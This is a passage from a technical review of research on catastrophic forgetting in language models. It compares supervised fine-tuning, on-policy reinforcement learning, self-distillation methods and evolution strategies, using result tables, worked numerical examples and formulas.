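Their tests on language models used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between one and eight billion weights. They trained each model on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown, and tested it on the other tasks plus mathematics and safety. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points:

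| Training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a small improvement. Supervised fine-tuning learned more only on the instruction task, and even then it lost more on other tasks than it gained. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most settings, but it mattered for Llama models on the instruction task. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, often learned less than GRPO but forgot much less than supervised fine-tuning. This again suggests that on-policy data is the main reason for reduced forgetting.

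### Self-generated data can be off-policy

The supervised fine-tuning in that table used answers from a larger Llama model. Chen and colleagues also tried a version they call Self-SFT, in which the original model wrote five answers to each prompt and then trained for two epochs (passes through the data) on the correct ones. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still forgot a lot when trained on general knowledge this way, losing 34.6 points on the other tasks, compared with 28.9 with the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

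A third version, Iterative-SFT, generated new answers only at the start of each epoch. In tests with two Qwen models on instruction following and general knowledge, it did at least as well as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Training therefore did not need fresh data at every step, which would have taken more compute to generate.

Self-generated data are on-policy only if the current version of the model generated them. Answers from the original model are therefore on-policy at the first update and become less so as training changes the model.

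KL alone does not easily explain this result. In the example with answers A, B and C, a developer could collect one batch of answers from the original model and keep only the correct ones, of which 80% would be B and 20% would be C. Among distributions that give only correct answers, this is already the closest to the original model. If KL were the whole explanation, training on these answers should work as well as reinforcement learning, at least with unlimited samples.

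A likely reason for the difference is that on-policy training has a natural stopping point. Let p(y) be the model's probability of answer y, and r(y) the reward. The expected update is

Σ p(y) · r(y) · ∇ ln p(y)

where ∇ ln p(y) has the same meaning as in SEAL's training rule. If every answer the model gives is correct, r is always 1 and the sum becomes Σ ∇p(y). Since the probabilities always add up to one, that sum is zero, and on average the model stops changing. A fixed dataset has no such stopping point. With five saved answers to a prompt, training keeps making those exact wordings more probable after the model can already solve the problem. Chen and colleagues did not test this account, and they say that the role of on-policy data still needs a theoretical explanation.

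SEAL's self-edits are also off-policy because the model writes them while it can see the passage, then trains on them without the passage. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested a similar approach, in which models rephrase documents before training on them. Rephrasing did not reliably reduce forgetting. When Qwen3-8B trained on invented news stories, its instruction-following score fell from 85.5% to 75.5% with the original stories and to 49.9% with its own rephrasings. A form of self-distillation worked better. It trains the model to match the predictions it makes when given extra context.

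Text by another model can also be fairly close to what the model being trained would write. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-32B supplied the training answers for two smaller models. Gemma-3-12B-IT, from a different family, showed forgetting on more tasks than Qwen3-14B-Base. On one set of difficult science questions unrelated to the training, Qwen3-14B-Base even did better after supervised fine-tuning than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

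The size of each update also affects forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the news stories reduced its mathematics score from 49.9% to 24.5%. With a learning rate chosen to limit forgetting, the score fell only to 45.2%, and the model still learned most of the new material, scoring 36.3% on it instead of 40.9%. Some of the forgetting in such comparisons may therefore come from training settings that make large updates. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this problem by trying many settings for both methods. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate for Self-SFT reduced forgetting but kept the model from reaching the same score on the new task.

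### Does a larger KL cause forgetting?

The best evidence for a causal role comes from the digit experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which fully correct set of labels was closest to the base model's predictions and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as reinforcement learning did. Both tests changed the data but kept the training method the same, so the data must have made the difference. However, both used a tiny network on a simple task, and Shenfeld and colleagues say there is no established mechanism by which a KL shift on a new task would damage old skills.

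Evidence from language models is less consistent. Chen and colleagues measured KL(base‖new) on 100 new-task examples and found a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting across models, methods and tasks. These are their results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

| Training task | Method | KL(base‖new) | Loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-SFT | 25.0 | 3.0 |
| Instructions | SFT | 47.8 | 6.2 |
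| Instructions | GRPO | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| General knowledge | Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge | SFT | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| General knowledge | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | Self-SFT | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | SFT | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting on every task, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But on general knowledge, SFT had three times the KL of Self-SFT and caused slightly less forgetting. KL is even less reliable for predicting forgetting across tasks. GRPO on Countdown had more than ten times the KL of Self-SFT on general knowledge, yet caused almost no forgetting.

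Padmanabhan and colleagues measured KL on the documents used for training, with two models and two sets of documents. Its correlation with forgetting ranged from +0.54 to −0.55. Each correlation used only six data points, so even the largest could easily be due to chance. The results give no sign of a strong relationship when models learn facts from documents, but they don't disprove that KL and forgetting are related. Some later theoretical work, including *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), assumes that KL predicts forgetting, so it isn't independent evidence that it does.

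Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, and reinforcement learning preserved more old ability than supervised fine-tuning despite a larger KL(base‖new). They also examined the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Of the heads that mattered for the task in the base model, about 68% still mattered after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that preserving the function of these heads may matter more than keeping the output probabilities similar.

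Unlike *RL's Razor*, however, their experiment measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one and started reinforcement learning from the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The result shows what happens in one small model when a developer adds reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, but it doesn't cleanly compare the two methods from the same starting point.

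### Long task sequences and larger models

Most of these experiments teach one new task, while a system that keeps improving has to learn many. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the models were less likely to have seen already. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B. GSPO is a newer relative of GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method. The last column covers 11 benchmarks outside the five tasks, on which the original model scored 59.5%.

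| Method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

GRPO and GSPO forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but they still lost 11 and 14 points. On-policy data reduced the damage without preventing it.

Luo and colleagues blame the choice of prompts. When developers add a KL penalty to GRPO, they normally calculate KL(new‖old) on the current task, where "old" is the model before that task. Forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on earlier tasks. The two can differ greatly if the tasks have little in common. Adding the usual penalty consistently reduced learning and did not consistently improve retention across three model sizes. (Luo and colleagues describe *RL's Razor* as partly crediting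 this penalty for reduced forgetting, but its explanation is on-policy sampling.)

They prove that KL(old‖new), measured on an earlier task, limits how much performance on that task can change:

change in average reward ≤ B · √(H/2 · KL)

B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average per token. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and a KL of 0.0001 nats per token, the limit is √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 100 points, which is the whole reward range and therefore no constraint. The formula shows why old-task KL matters, but it gives a useful guarantee only for very small changes.

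CPO is designed to keep that KL low without storing old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalizes further changes to them during later tasks. This resembles elastic weight consolidation, but without the separate calculation of which weights matter. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, almost the same as GSPO, so the choice of weights mattered.

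Results for reinforcement learning are more favourable in robot experiments. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), large pretrained robot-control models forgot little when they learned a sequence of tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, but forgot a lot when trained with supervised fine-tuning instead. *Simple Recipe Works* attributes the low forgetting partly to the size of the pretrained models, since a model with many weights can change in more directions without disturbing what it knows. On-policy data may therefore work best when a model is large relative to the task.

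Evidence on the effect of model size is limited. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their chemistry test with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights and found the same trade-off at every size, but they ran only supervised fine-tuning at the larger sizes. Chen and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion weights. It is still unclear whether on-policy training protects the largest commercial models equally well, especially over many tasks.

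## Can a model act as its own teacher without losing old skills?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers (on-policy), but it needs a way to score every answer. For many tasks, a developer has only examples of good answers. Supervised fine-tuning can use those examples, but they are off-policy. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which learns from examples while training the model only on answers it produces itself.

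SDFT relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to follow an example in its prompt without any change to its weights. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains a question and a good answer to it, called a demonstration, while the student's prompt contains only the question. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to answer as if the demonstration were still in its prompt.

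### One training step

For a question x with a demonstration c, a training step works like this:

1. The student writes an answer y to the question.
2. At each position in that answer, the program calculates the student's probabilities for the next token, given the question and the answer so far.
3. It calculates the teacher's probabilities at the same position, with the demonstration added to the prompt.
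4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

The teacher doesn't write anything during training. Its prompt presents the demonstration as an example response and then asks for "a response of your own", which discourages copying. The loss is

L(θ) = KL(student‖teacher) = E[ln(π_θ(y|x) / π(y|x, c))]

where π_θ(y|x) is the student's probability of the answer, π(y|x, c) is the teacher's, and E is the average over answers that the student writes. Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with this direction of KL, but report that KL(teacher‖student) worked best in practice. Training is on-policy in both cases because the student writes the answers.

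Suppose an assistant can call a tool named findTrains, which needs two stations and a time in 24-hour format. A user wants a train from York to Leeds after 6 pm. The demonstration is a call with the values "York", "Leeds" and "18:00". The student gets the stations right but tends to write the time as "6 pm". When it reaches the time, the (invented) probabilities are:

| Next token | Student | Teacher |
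|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The loss at this position is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 1.62 nats. At "York", where student and teacher agree, it is close to zero. The update therefore mostly changes how the model writes times. Supervised fine-tuning would raise the probability of every token in the demonstration, including wording that doesn't affect whether the call is correct.

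The teacher has its own copy of the weights, φ, which follows the student's weights slowly:

φ ← αθ + (1 − α)φ

The teacher's weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's. Shenfeld and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.05 for α, the fraction of the student's current weights mixed into the teacher at each step. A frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results, because it didn't improve along with the student. Using the student's current weights for the teacher made training unstable, because small random changes in the student also changed the target it was learning from.

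### Is the teacher good enough?

Shenfeld and colleagues show that SDFT is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward:

r = ln π(y|x, c) − ln π(y|x)

An answer gets a high reward if the demonstration makes it more probable. This reward is useful only if the teacher answers well. The teacher must also stay close to the original model, or the student will have to change a lot to match the teacher.

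Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, a set of requests that each require the right tool call. The model solved 42% of the requests on its own and 100% as the teacher, with a demonstration in its prompt. Each demonstration already contained the correct call for the same request, so the perfect score shows that the model can use a demonstration but doesn't show that it could solve new requests. They also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests it wasn't just copying. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, measured as KL(new‖base), compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

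### What SDFT learned and kept

The main experiments trained the same Qwen model on chemistry questions, tool use or medical questions. Retention is the average score on six older benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, programming and instruction following. The original model averaged 65.5% on them.

| New skill | Original model | After SFT | After SDFT | Old benchmarks after SFT | Old benchmarks after SDFT |
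|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

SDFT learned more than supervised fine-tuning in all three cases, and its average score on the old benchmarks fell by at most one point. The loss on a single benchmark could be larger. After chemistry training, SDFT's instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, while its programming score rose. Supervised fine-tuning cut instruction following to 35.3%.

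After supervised fine-tuning, a repair stage trained the model to match the original model on general prompts. This brought the old-benchmark average back up to between 60.2% and 63.7%, still below SDFT on every task.

Another experiment taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its pretraining. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles. The teacher's prompt contained both the article and the answer.

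| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

SDFT's advantage was largest on indirect questions, which might ask, for example, which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025 without naming a disaster. This suggests that the model could use the facts beyond the answers it had practised. The result depended on good teaching material, and the share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75% when the teacher's prompt contained only the article. These scores measure how well the model learned the new facts, not how much older knowledge it retained.

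Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on all three skills in sequence. With SDFT, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, performance on a skill dropped as soon as training moved to the next. Their graph scales each skill from 0, the original score, to 1, the best score by either method, so it doesn't show how many points each model lost. The test also covered only three skills, which is few for a system meant to keep learning.

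On-policy answers, which the model generates itself during training, explain part of SDFT's advantage on the tool-use task. The researchers also trained models on fixed sets of answers that the same teacher had written. These models did better than those trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than those trained with SDFT.

### Conditions and costs

SDFT requires a model that is already good at learning from examples in its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points with a 7-billion-weight model and by seven points with a 14-billion-weight model. SDFT also had trouble with large changes in behaviour, such as getting a model that didn't write out its reasoning to start doing so.

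A model that acts as its own teacher can preserve its existing reasoning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, on medical examples without written reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened its responses and reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and kept most of the response length.

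SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the model writes fresh answers during training. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", and use them when there is no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this, although the researchers call the fix a heuristic.

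### Learning from feedback and revised answers

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which replaces the demonstration with feedback on the student's attempt. In one example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the teacher gives a lower probability to the "+ 1", while most other tokens keep roughly the same probability. Training then makes the student less likely to write the "+ 1".

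The feedback can be an error message, a failed test or a correct answer from another attempt at the same question. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from earlier experiments, uses only a score. The two methods therefore judge tokens differently:

GRPO: score of this answer − average score of the group

SDPO: ln(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

GRPO applies one number to the whole answer, while SDPO applies a separate number to each possible token at each position. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and GRPO provides no training signal, but SDPO can still use the error messages.

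SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on recent programming-contest problems from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. The model seemed to forget slightly less with SDPO, though a 0.6-point difference after training on one task is weak evidence.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) first trains a model to revise its own answers. A checker marks each answer right or wrong. The program then prompts the model to rephrase a right answer or redo a wrong one, and trains it on the revisions that pass. This reviser then becomes a fixed teacher. The teacher's prompt contains the student's answer and the checker's verdict, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The aim is for the student to produce the better answer on its first attempt.

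### Forgetting over four tasks

*Denser ≠ Better* tested SDPO on a longer sequence. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order, and tested it on ten benchmarks after each stage. The teacher's prompt contained a correct solution from an earlier attempt. In one version of SDPO the teacher was frozen, and in another it took in 5% of the student's weights at each step. These are the averages over all ten benchmarks:

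| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, 5% teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics | 64.5% | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| Science | 66.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Tool use | 69.1% | 59.0% | 0.1% |
| Coding | 69.9% | 52.6% | 0.0% |

With the frozen teacher, SDPO learned faster at first. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end, SDPO had fallen to 34.4% and GRPO had risen to 57.3%.

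Some of SDPO's decline was a failure to learn. Its score on the tool-use task fell from 48.5% to 37.4% during the stage meant to teach tool use, and then to 9.9% after coding. Training the original model with SDPO on tool use alone raised the score to 55.5%, so the earlier stages had made the model harder to teach.

The model with the 5% teacher ended up repeatedly printing the command that draws a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science prompts had asked for that box, but the tool-use prompts hadn't. *Denser ≠ Better* attributes the collapse to a feedback loop in which the student writes the command often, the weight updates pass this tendency to the teacher, and the teacher's probabilities then reinforce it in the student. Randomly leaving 75% of tokens out of the loss raised the average after the third stage to 23.5%, which is still very poor.

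### Unstable and poorly aligned teachers

The researchers' explanation has two parts, the first being that a teacher can change too quickly. After mathematics training alone, the 5% teacher produced an AIME score of 34.4%, compared with 56.4% for the frozen one. The score was 57.9% with a teacher that took in only 0.5% of the student's weights at each step, and 57.5% with one that copied the student only every ten steps. Hübotter and colleagues had also found that an unregularized teacher, which always used the student's latest weights, did much worse than a slowly changing one.

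The other part is that the teacher may shift probability toward one correct answer over others that are just as good. In the earlier example, the base model gives wrong answer A 50% of the time and right answers B and C 40% and 10% of the time. If the solution in the teacher's prompt is C, the teacher might give 10% to A, 20% to B and 70% to C. This distribution is 90% correct and 1.06 nats from the base model. The closest distribution that is also 90% correct gives 10% to A, 72% to B and 18% to C, and is 0.37 nats away. The other 0.69 nats come from the teacher's shift from B toward C.

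*Denser ≠ Better* proves this in general. For a teacher distribution T and the closest equally successful distribution Q,

KL(T‖base) − KL(Q‖base) = KL(T‖Q) ≥ 0

The extra distance is zero only when the teacher matches Q exactly. The link between this distance and forgetting is still an assumption. In a related criticism, *iSDFT* (2026) faults SDFT for using a loss that treats the teacher as the complete target, not just as a sign of which way to improve.

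A teacher with the solution in its prompt may also reason in a way that doesn't suit a student without it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) argues that expressions of doubt help a model keep alternatives open, and that without them it may commit too early to a wrong idea. A teacher that already has the solution has less reason to express doubt. Hübotter and colleagues, however, present SDPO's short answers as an advantage. In one chemistry example, SDPO used 764 tokens while GRPO used 5,549, many of them on repeated calculations. Whether shorter reasoning helps probably depends on whether the task needs the extra checking.

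Some of the forgetting may also come from the training settings. *Denser ≠ Better* used a learning rate for SDPO ten times as high as for GRPO, following the original SDPO work, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of larger updates from that of the teacher. Halving the total weight change after mathematics training recovered some of the lost science and logic scores but lowered the AIME score by about five points.

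### Do the findings conflict?

The SDFT results and *Denser ≠ Better* are mostly compatible, because they compare different methods. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. *Denser ≠ Better* found that SDPO forgets more than GRPO, and it didn't test SDFT. Self-distillation could forget less than supervised fine-tuning but more than GRPO. One experiment in *Denser ≠ Better* fits this order. Qwen3-4B-Instruct started at 51.6% and, after learning three tasks, finished at 71.8% with GRPO, 11.6% with SDPO and 0% with supervised fine-tuning. But 11.6% is close to total failure, and far worse than the retention that Shenfeld and colleagues reported for SDFT.

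The two studies also used different teachers and models. SDFT used demonstrations from a dataset or a stronger model and trained a model that normally gives fairly short answers. *Denser ≠ Better* used solutions from the model's own attempts and mostly trained models that reason at length, which gives the teacher many more tokens through which to pass on a bad habit. The teacher's update speed can't be the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried a range that included 5%.

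The SDPO papers agree where their experiments overlap, though they seem to contradict each other more directly. Hübotter and colleagues measured forgetting after training on coding alone. When *Denser ≠ Better* trained the original model on coding alone, SDPO with a frozen teacher averaged 67.2% on the eight benchmarks outside coding, compared with 64.4% for GRPO and 64.1% before training. The severe losses came after training on several tasks in a row. They were milder in another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, where SDPO finished the four tasks with an average of 45.6%, close to the model's starting average of 46.0%, while GRPO rose to 59.9%.

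*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that self-distillation can learn new tasks while keeping the ability to produce earlier correct answers. In the same model, supervised fine-tuning keeps old answers that are compatible with the new task but drives the probability of conflicting ones towards zero. The losses in *Denser ≠ Better* show that real training doesn't always behave like the simplified model.

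Later experiments with SDFT also gave mixed results. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (2026), SDFT raised the score on a forgotten science skill by 6.5 points, to 62.5%, without lowering the tool-use score. Replay raised the science score further, to 66.2%, but needed old data and left the tool-use score about two points lower than SDFT did. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a method called SDFT scored 23 to 32 points below ordinary replay on MeetingBank, a collection of meeting transcripts and summaries. It attributes the gap to the teacher limiting how far the model can move when a new task requires a large change. The result may concern an older method with the same abbreviation, which trains on saved answers, but the explanation matches the difficulty Shenfeld and colleagues had with large changes in behaviour.

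## Do evolution strategies make a model forget more?

Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-distillation all calculate how a change in each weight would affect the loss. Evolution strategies (ES) instead score random changes to the weights. In 2026, three research groups tested whether this damages a model's older abilities and reached different conclusions.

### How the algorithm works

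Each update has four steps:

1. The program makes N variants of the model by adding random noise to every weight.
2. Each variant answers the same training questions, and a checker scores the answers.
3. The program converts each score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average.
4. It multiplies each variant's noise by that variant's z-score, averages the results, and adds a small fraction of the average to the original weights.

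As a formula,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α · (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ

Here θₜ is the weights after t updates, εₙ is the noise for variant n, Zₙ is that variant's z-score, and α is the learning rate. Variant n has the weights θₜ + σεₙ, where σ sets the size of the noise.

Suppose a model has only two weights, 1.000 and 2.000, and the program tries four variants:

| Variant | Noise on weight 1 | Noise on weight 2 | Score | z-score |
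|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +0.4 | 50% | +1 |
| B | +0.6 | −1.2 | 50% | +1 |
| C | −0.8 | +0.9 | 30% | −1 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.1 | 30% | −1 |

Weight 1: (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7

Weight 2: (0.4 − 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = −0.4

With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weights are 1.007 and 1.996. Both variants with a higher first weight did well, so raising it probably helps. The second weight would probably have changed even if it had no effect on this task, because four random numbers rarely cancel out exactly.

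### Why the method came back

ES needs only a score for each variant, so it runs the model forwards and never calculates a gradient. Calculating a gradient means working backwards through the model's layers, which takes a lot of memory for intermediate results. ES also scores whole answers, so it doesn't have to work out how much each word in a long answer contributed to the score.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained models with up to eight billion weights using only 30 variants per update. To save memory, their program stores the random seed that generates each variant's noise instead of the noise itself. Earlier projects often tested 10,000 or more variants per update on models with a few million weights at most, and researchers had mostly assumed random search would fail in a model with billions.

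They tested it on Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. On all seven models, ES beat every reinforcement learning method they tried. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, for example, rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with ES, compared with 43.8% for the best reinforcement learning method.

The researchers also saw signs that ES might preserve older abilities. When they trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers, one ES setting produced a KL(new‖base) of 0.27, while a GRPO setting with a similar reward produced 1.59. They took low KL as a sign that the model hadn't forgotten what it learned in pretraining, but KL measures forgetting only indirectly and, as the earlier experiments showed, not always reliably.

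### The case that ES causes forgetting

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested older abilities directly. It first compared ES with GRPO on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, using 200 training questions per task and a population of 30. GRPO did slightly better in most cases. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO reached 56.4% and ES reached 53.0%. The gap was much larger with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where GRPO reached 37.6% and ES reached 15.2%.

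To measure forgetting, the Qwen model was trained on Countdown and saved versions were tested on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. ES had almost reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

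Abdi and colleagues then measured how far each method had moved the weights, as the square root of the summed squared changes. After 500 updates, the ES model was about 1,000 times as far from the original as the GRPO model. GRPO left about 95% of the weights within one millionth of their old values, while ES moved most of them by more than that.

The two-weight example shows how this could harm unrelated abilities. The second weight has no effect on Countdown, but it might matter for French. Countdown scores carry no information about French, so the weight drifts at random and training doesn't correct it. One such change is harmless, but billions could add up. GRPO, by contrast, calculates each weight's effect on the training objective, so weights with little effect barely move.

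Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that their population of 30 makes the updates noisy and that a larger one would give more stable results. They also acknowledge that they tracked only one older ability, which can't show everything the model lost or kept. Their GRPO runs included a small KL penalty, while their ES runs had none. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the result, because models trained with GRPO also kept their general knowledge without a penalty in the next set of experiments.

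### A random walk through the weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the large distance as a random walk. If a weight doesn't affect the score, each update moves it by a random amount with variance α²/N. Over T updates in a model with d such weights, the expected squared distance is

E‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²Td/N

Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has about four billion weights. They used α = 0.00075 and N = 30, and trained for 100 updates on each task. The formula gives a distance of √(0.00075² × 100 × 4 billion / 30) ≈ 87 after one task and 173 after four. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. Nearly all the movement was therefore what random drift would produce, with a comparatively tiny useful change mixed in. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 after one task and 1.8 after four.

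According to the same formula, cutting the population from 10,000 variants to 30 makes the random drift about 18 times as large, if the learning rate and number of updates stay the same.

But moving a long way in weight space doesn't necessarily do much damage. Hoy and colleagues moved models in different directions and tested them on general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval). Moving in the ES direction lowered these scores about as much as moving the same distance in a random direction, while moving in GRPO's direction lowered them faster. So a model that moves 100 times as far under ES as under GRPO doesn't lose 100 times as much. Hoy and colleagues picture the original model as sitting on a broad plateau, where random movement has little effect until it goes past the edge.

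Their forgetting results were mixed. They trained on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), in that order, with 200 training questions per task. The general benchmarks changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Original model | ES after four tasks | GRPO after four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Models trained with ES lost general knowledge at every stage but improved at following instructions. Hoy and colleagues describe ES with 100 updates per task as comparatively stable on the tasks themselves. However, average Countdown accuracy over three runs fell from 74.5% just after training on Countdown to 64.9% at the end. The result varied a lot between runs. With GRPO, average accuracy rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with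 ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

With 300 updates per task instead of 100, ES scored higher on each task when trained on that task alone, but lost much more of its performance on earlier tasks when trained on the tasks in sequence.

### The case that overfitting is to blame

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that models trained with ES largely keep their older abilities under suitable settings. They think overfitting explains the HellaSwag result better than distance does. The Countdown model trained on the same 200 questions for hundreds of updates, so it may have become too specialised in them.

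They trained three models for two passes through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a fourth for one pass through DeepScaleR, a larger and harder set. The ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far from the original as the GRPO models did. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on five benchmarks other than GSM8K. "Best of 32" counts a question as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is right.

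| Model | ES, one attempt | GRPO, one attempt | ES, best of 32 | GRPO, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +1.4 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

None of these models shows anything like a collapse. The smallest model, which lost HellaSwag accuracy in the Countdown experiment, went from 60.6% to 60.7% here on CommonsenseQA, another common-sense benchmark. Ba and colleagues conclude that ES preserves these abilities better than GRPO, but their evidence comes from scores that use many attempts per question. ES did better with all three models on best of 16 and best of 32, and with two of the three when the most common of 32 answers was scored. On single attempts, which are closer to how people normally use a model, GRPO did better with all three.

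The models also learned less from ES. With ES, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct improved on GSM8K from 70.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.1% under GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse. Because these runs changed the models' behaviour so little, they are a weak test of whether learning something new makes a model forget what it already knew.

To see which weight changes matter, they also undid the smallest 79% of the changes in the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. GSM8K accuracy fell only from 73.4% to 73.0%, so the largest 21% of the changes were enough for nearly all of the gain. But those changes also accounted for 84% of the distance from the original model. The test covered only the task the model had trained on, so it can't show whether the small changes harm older abilities.

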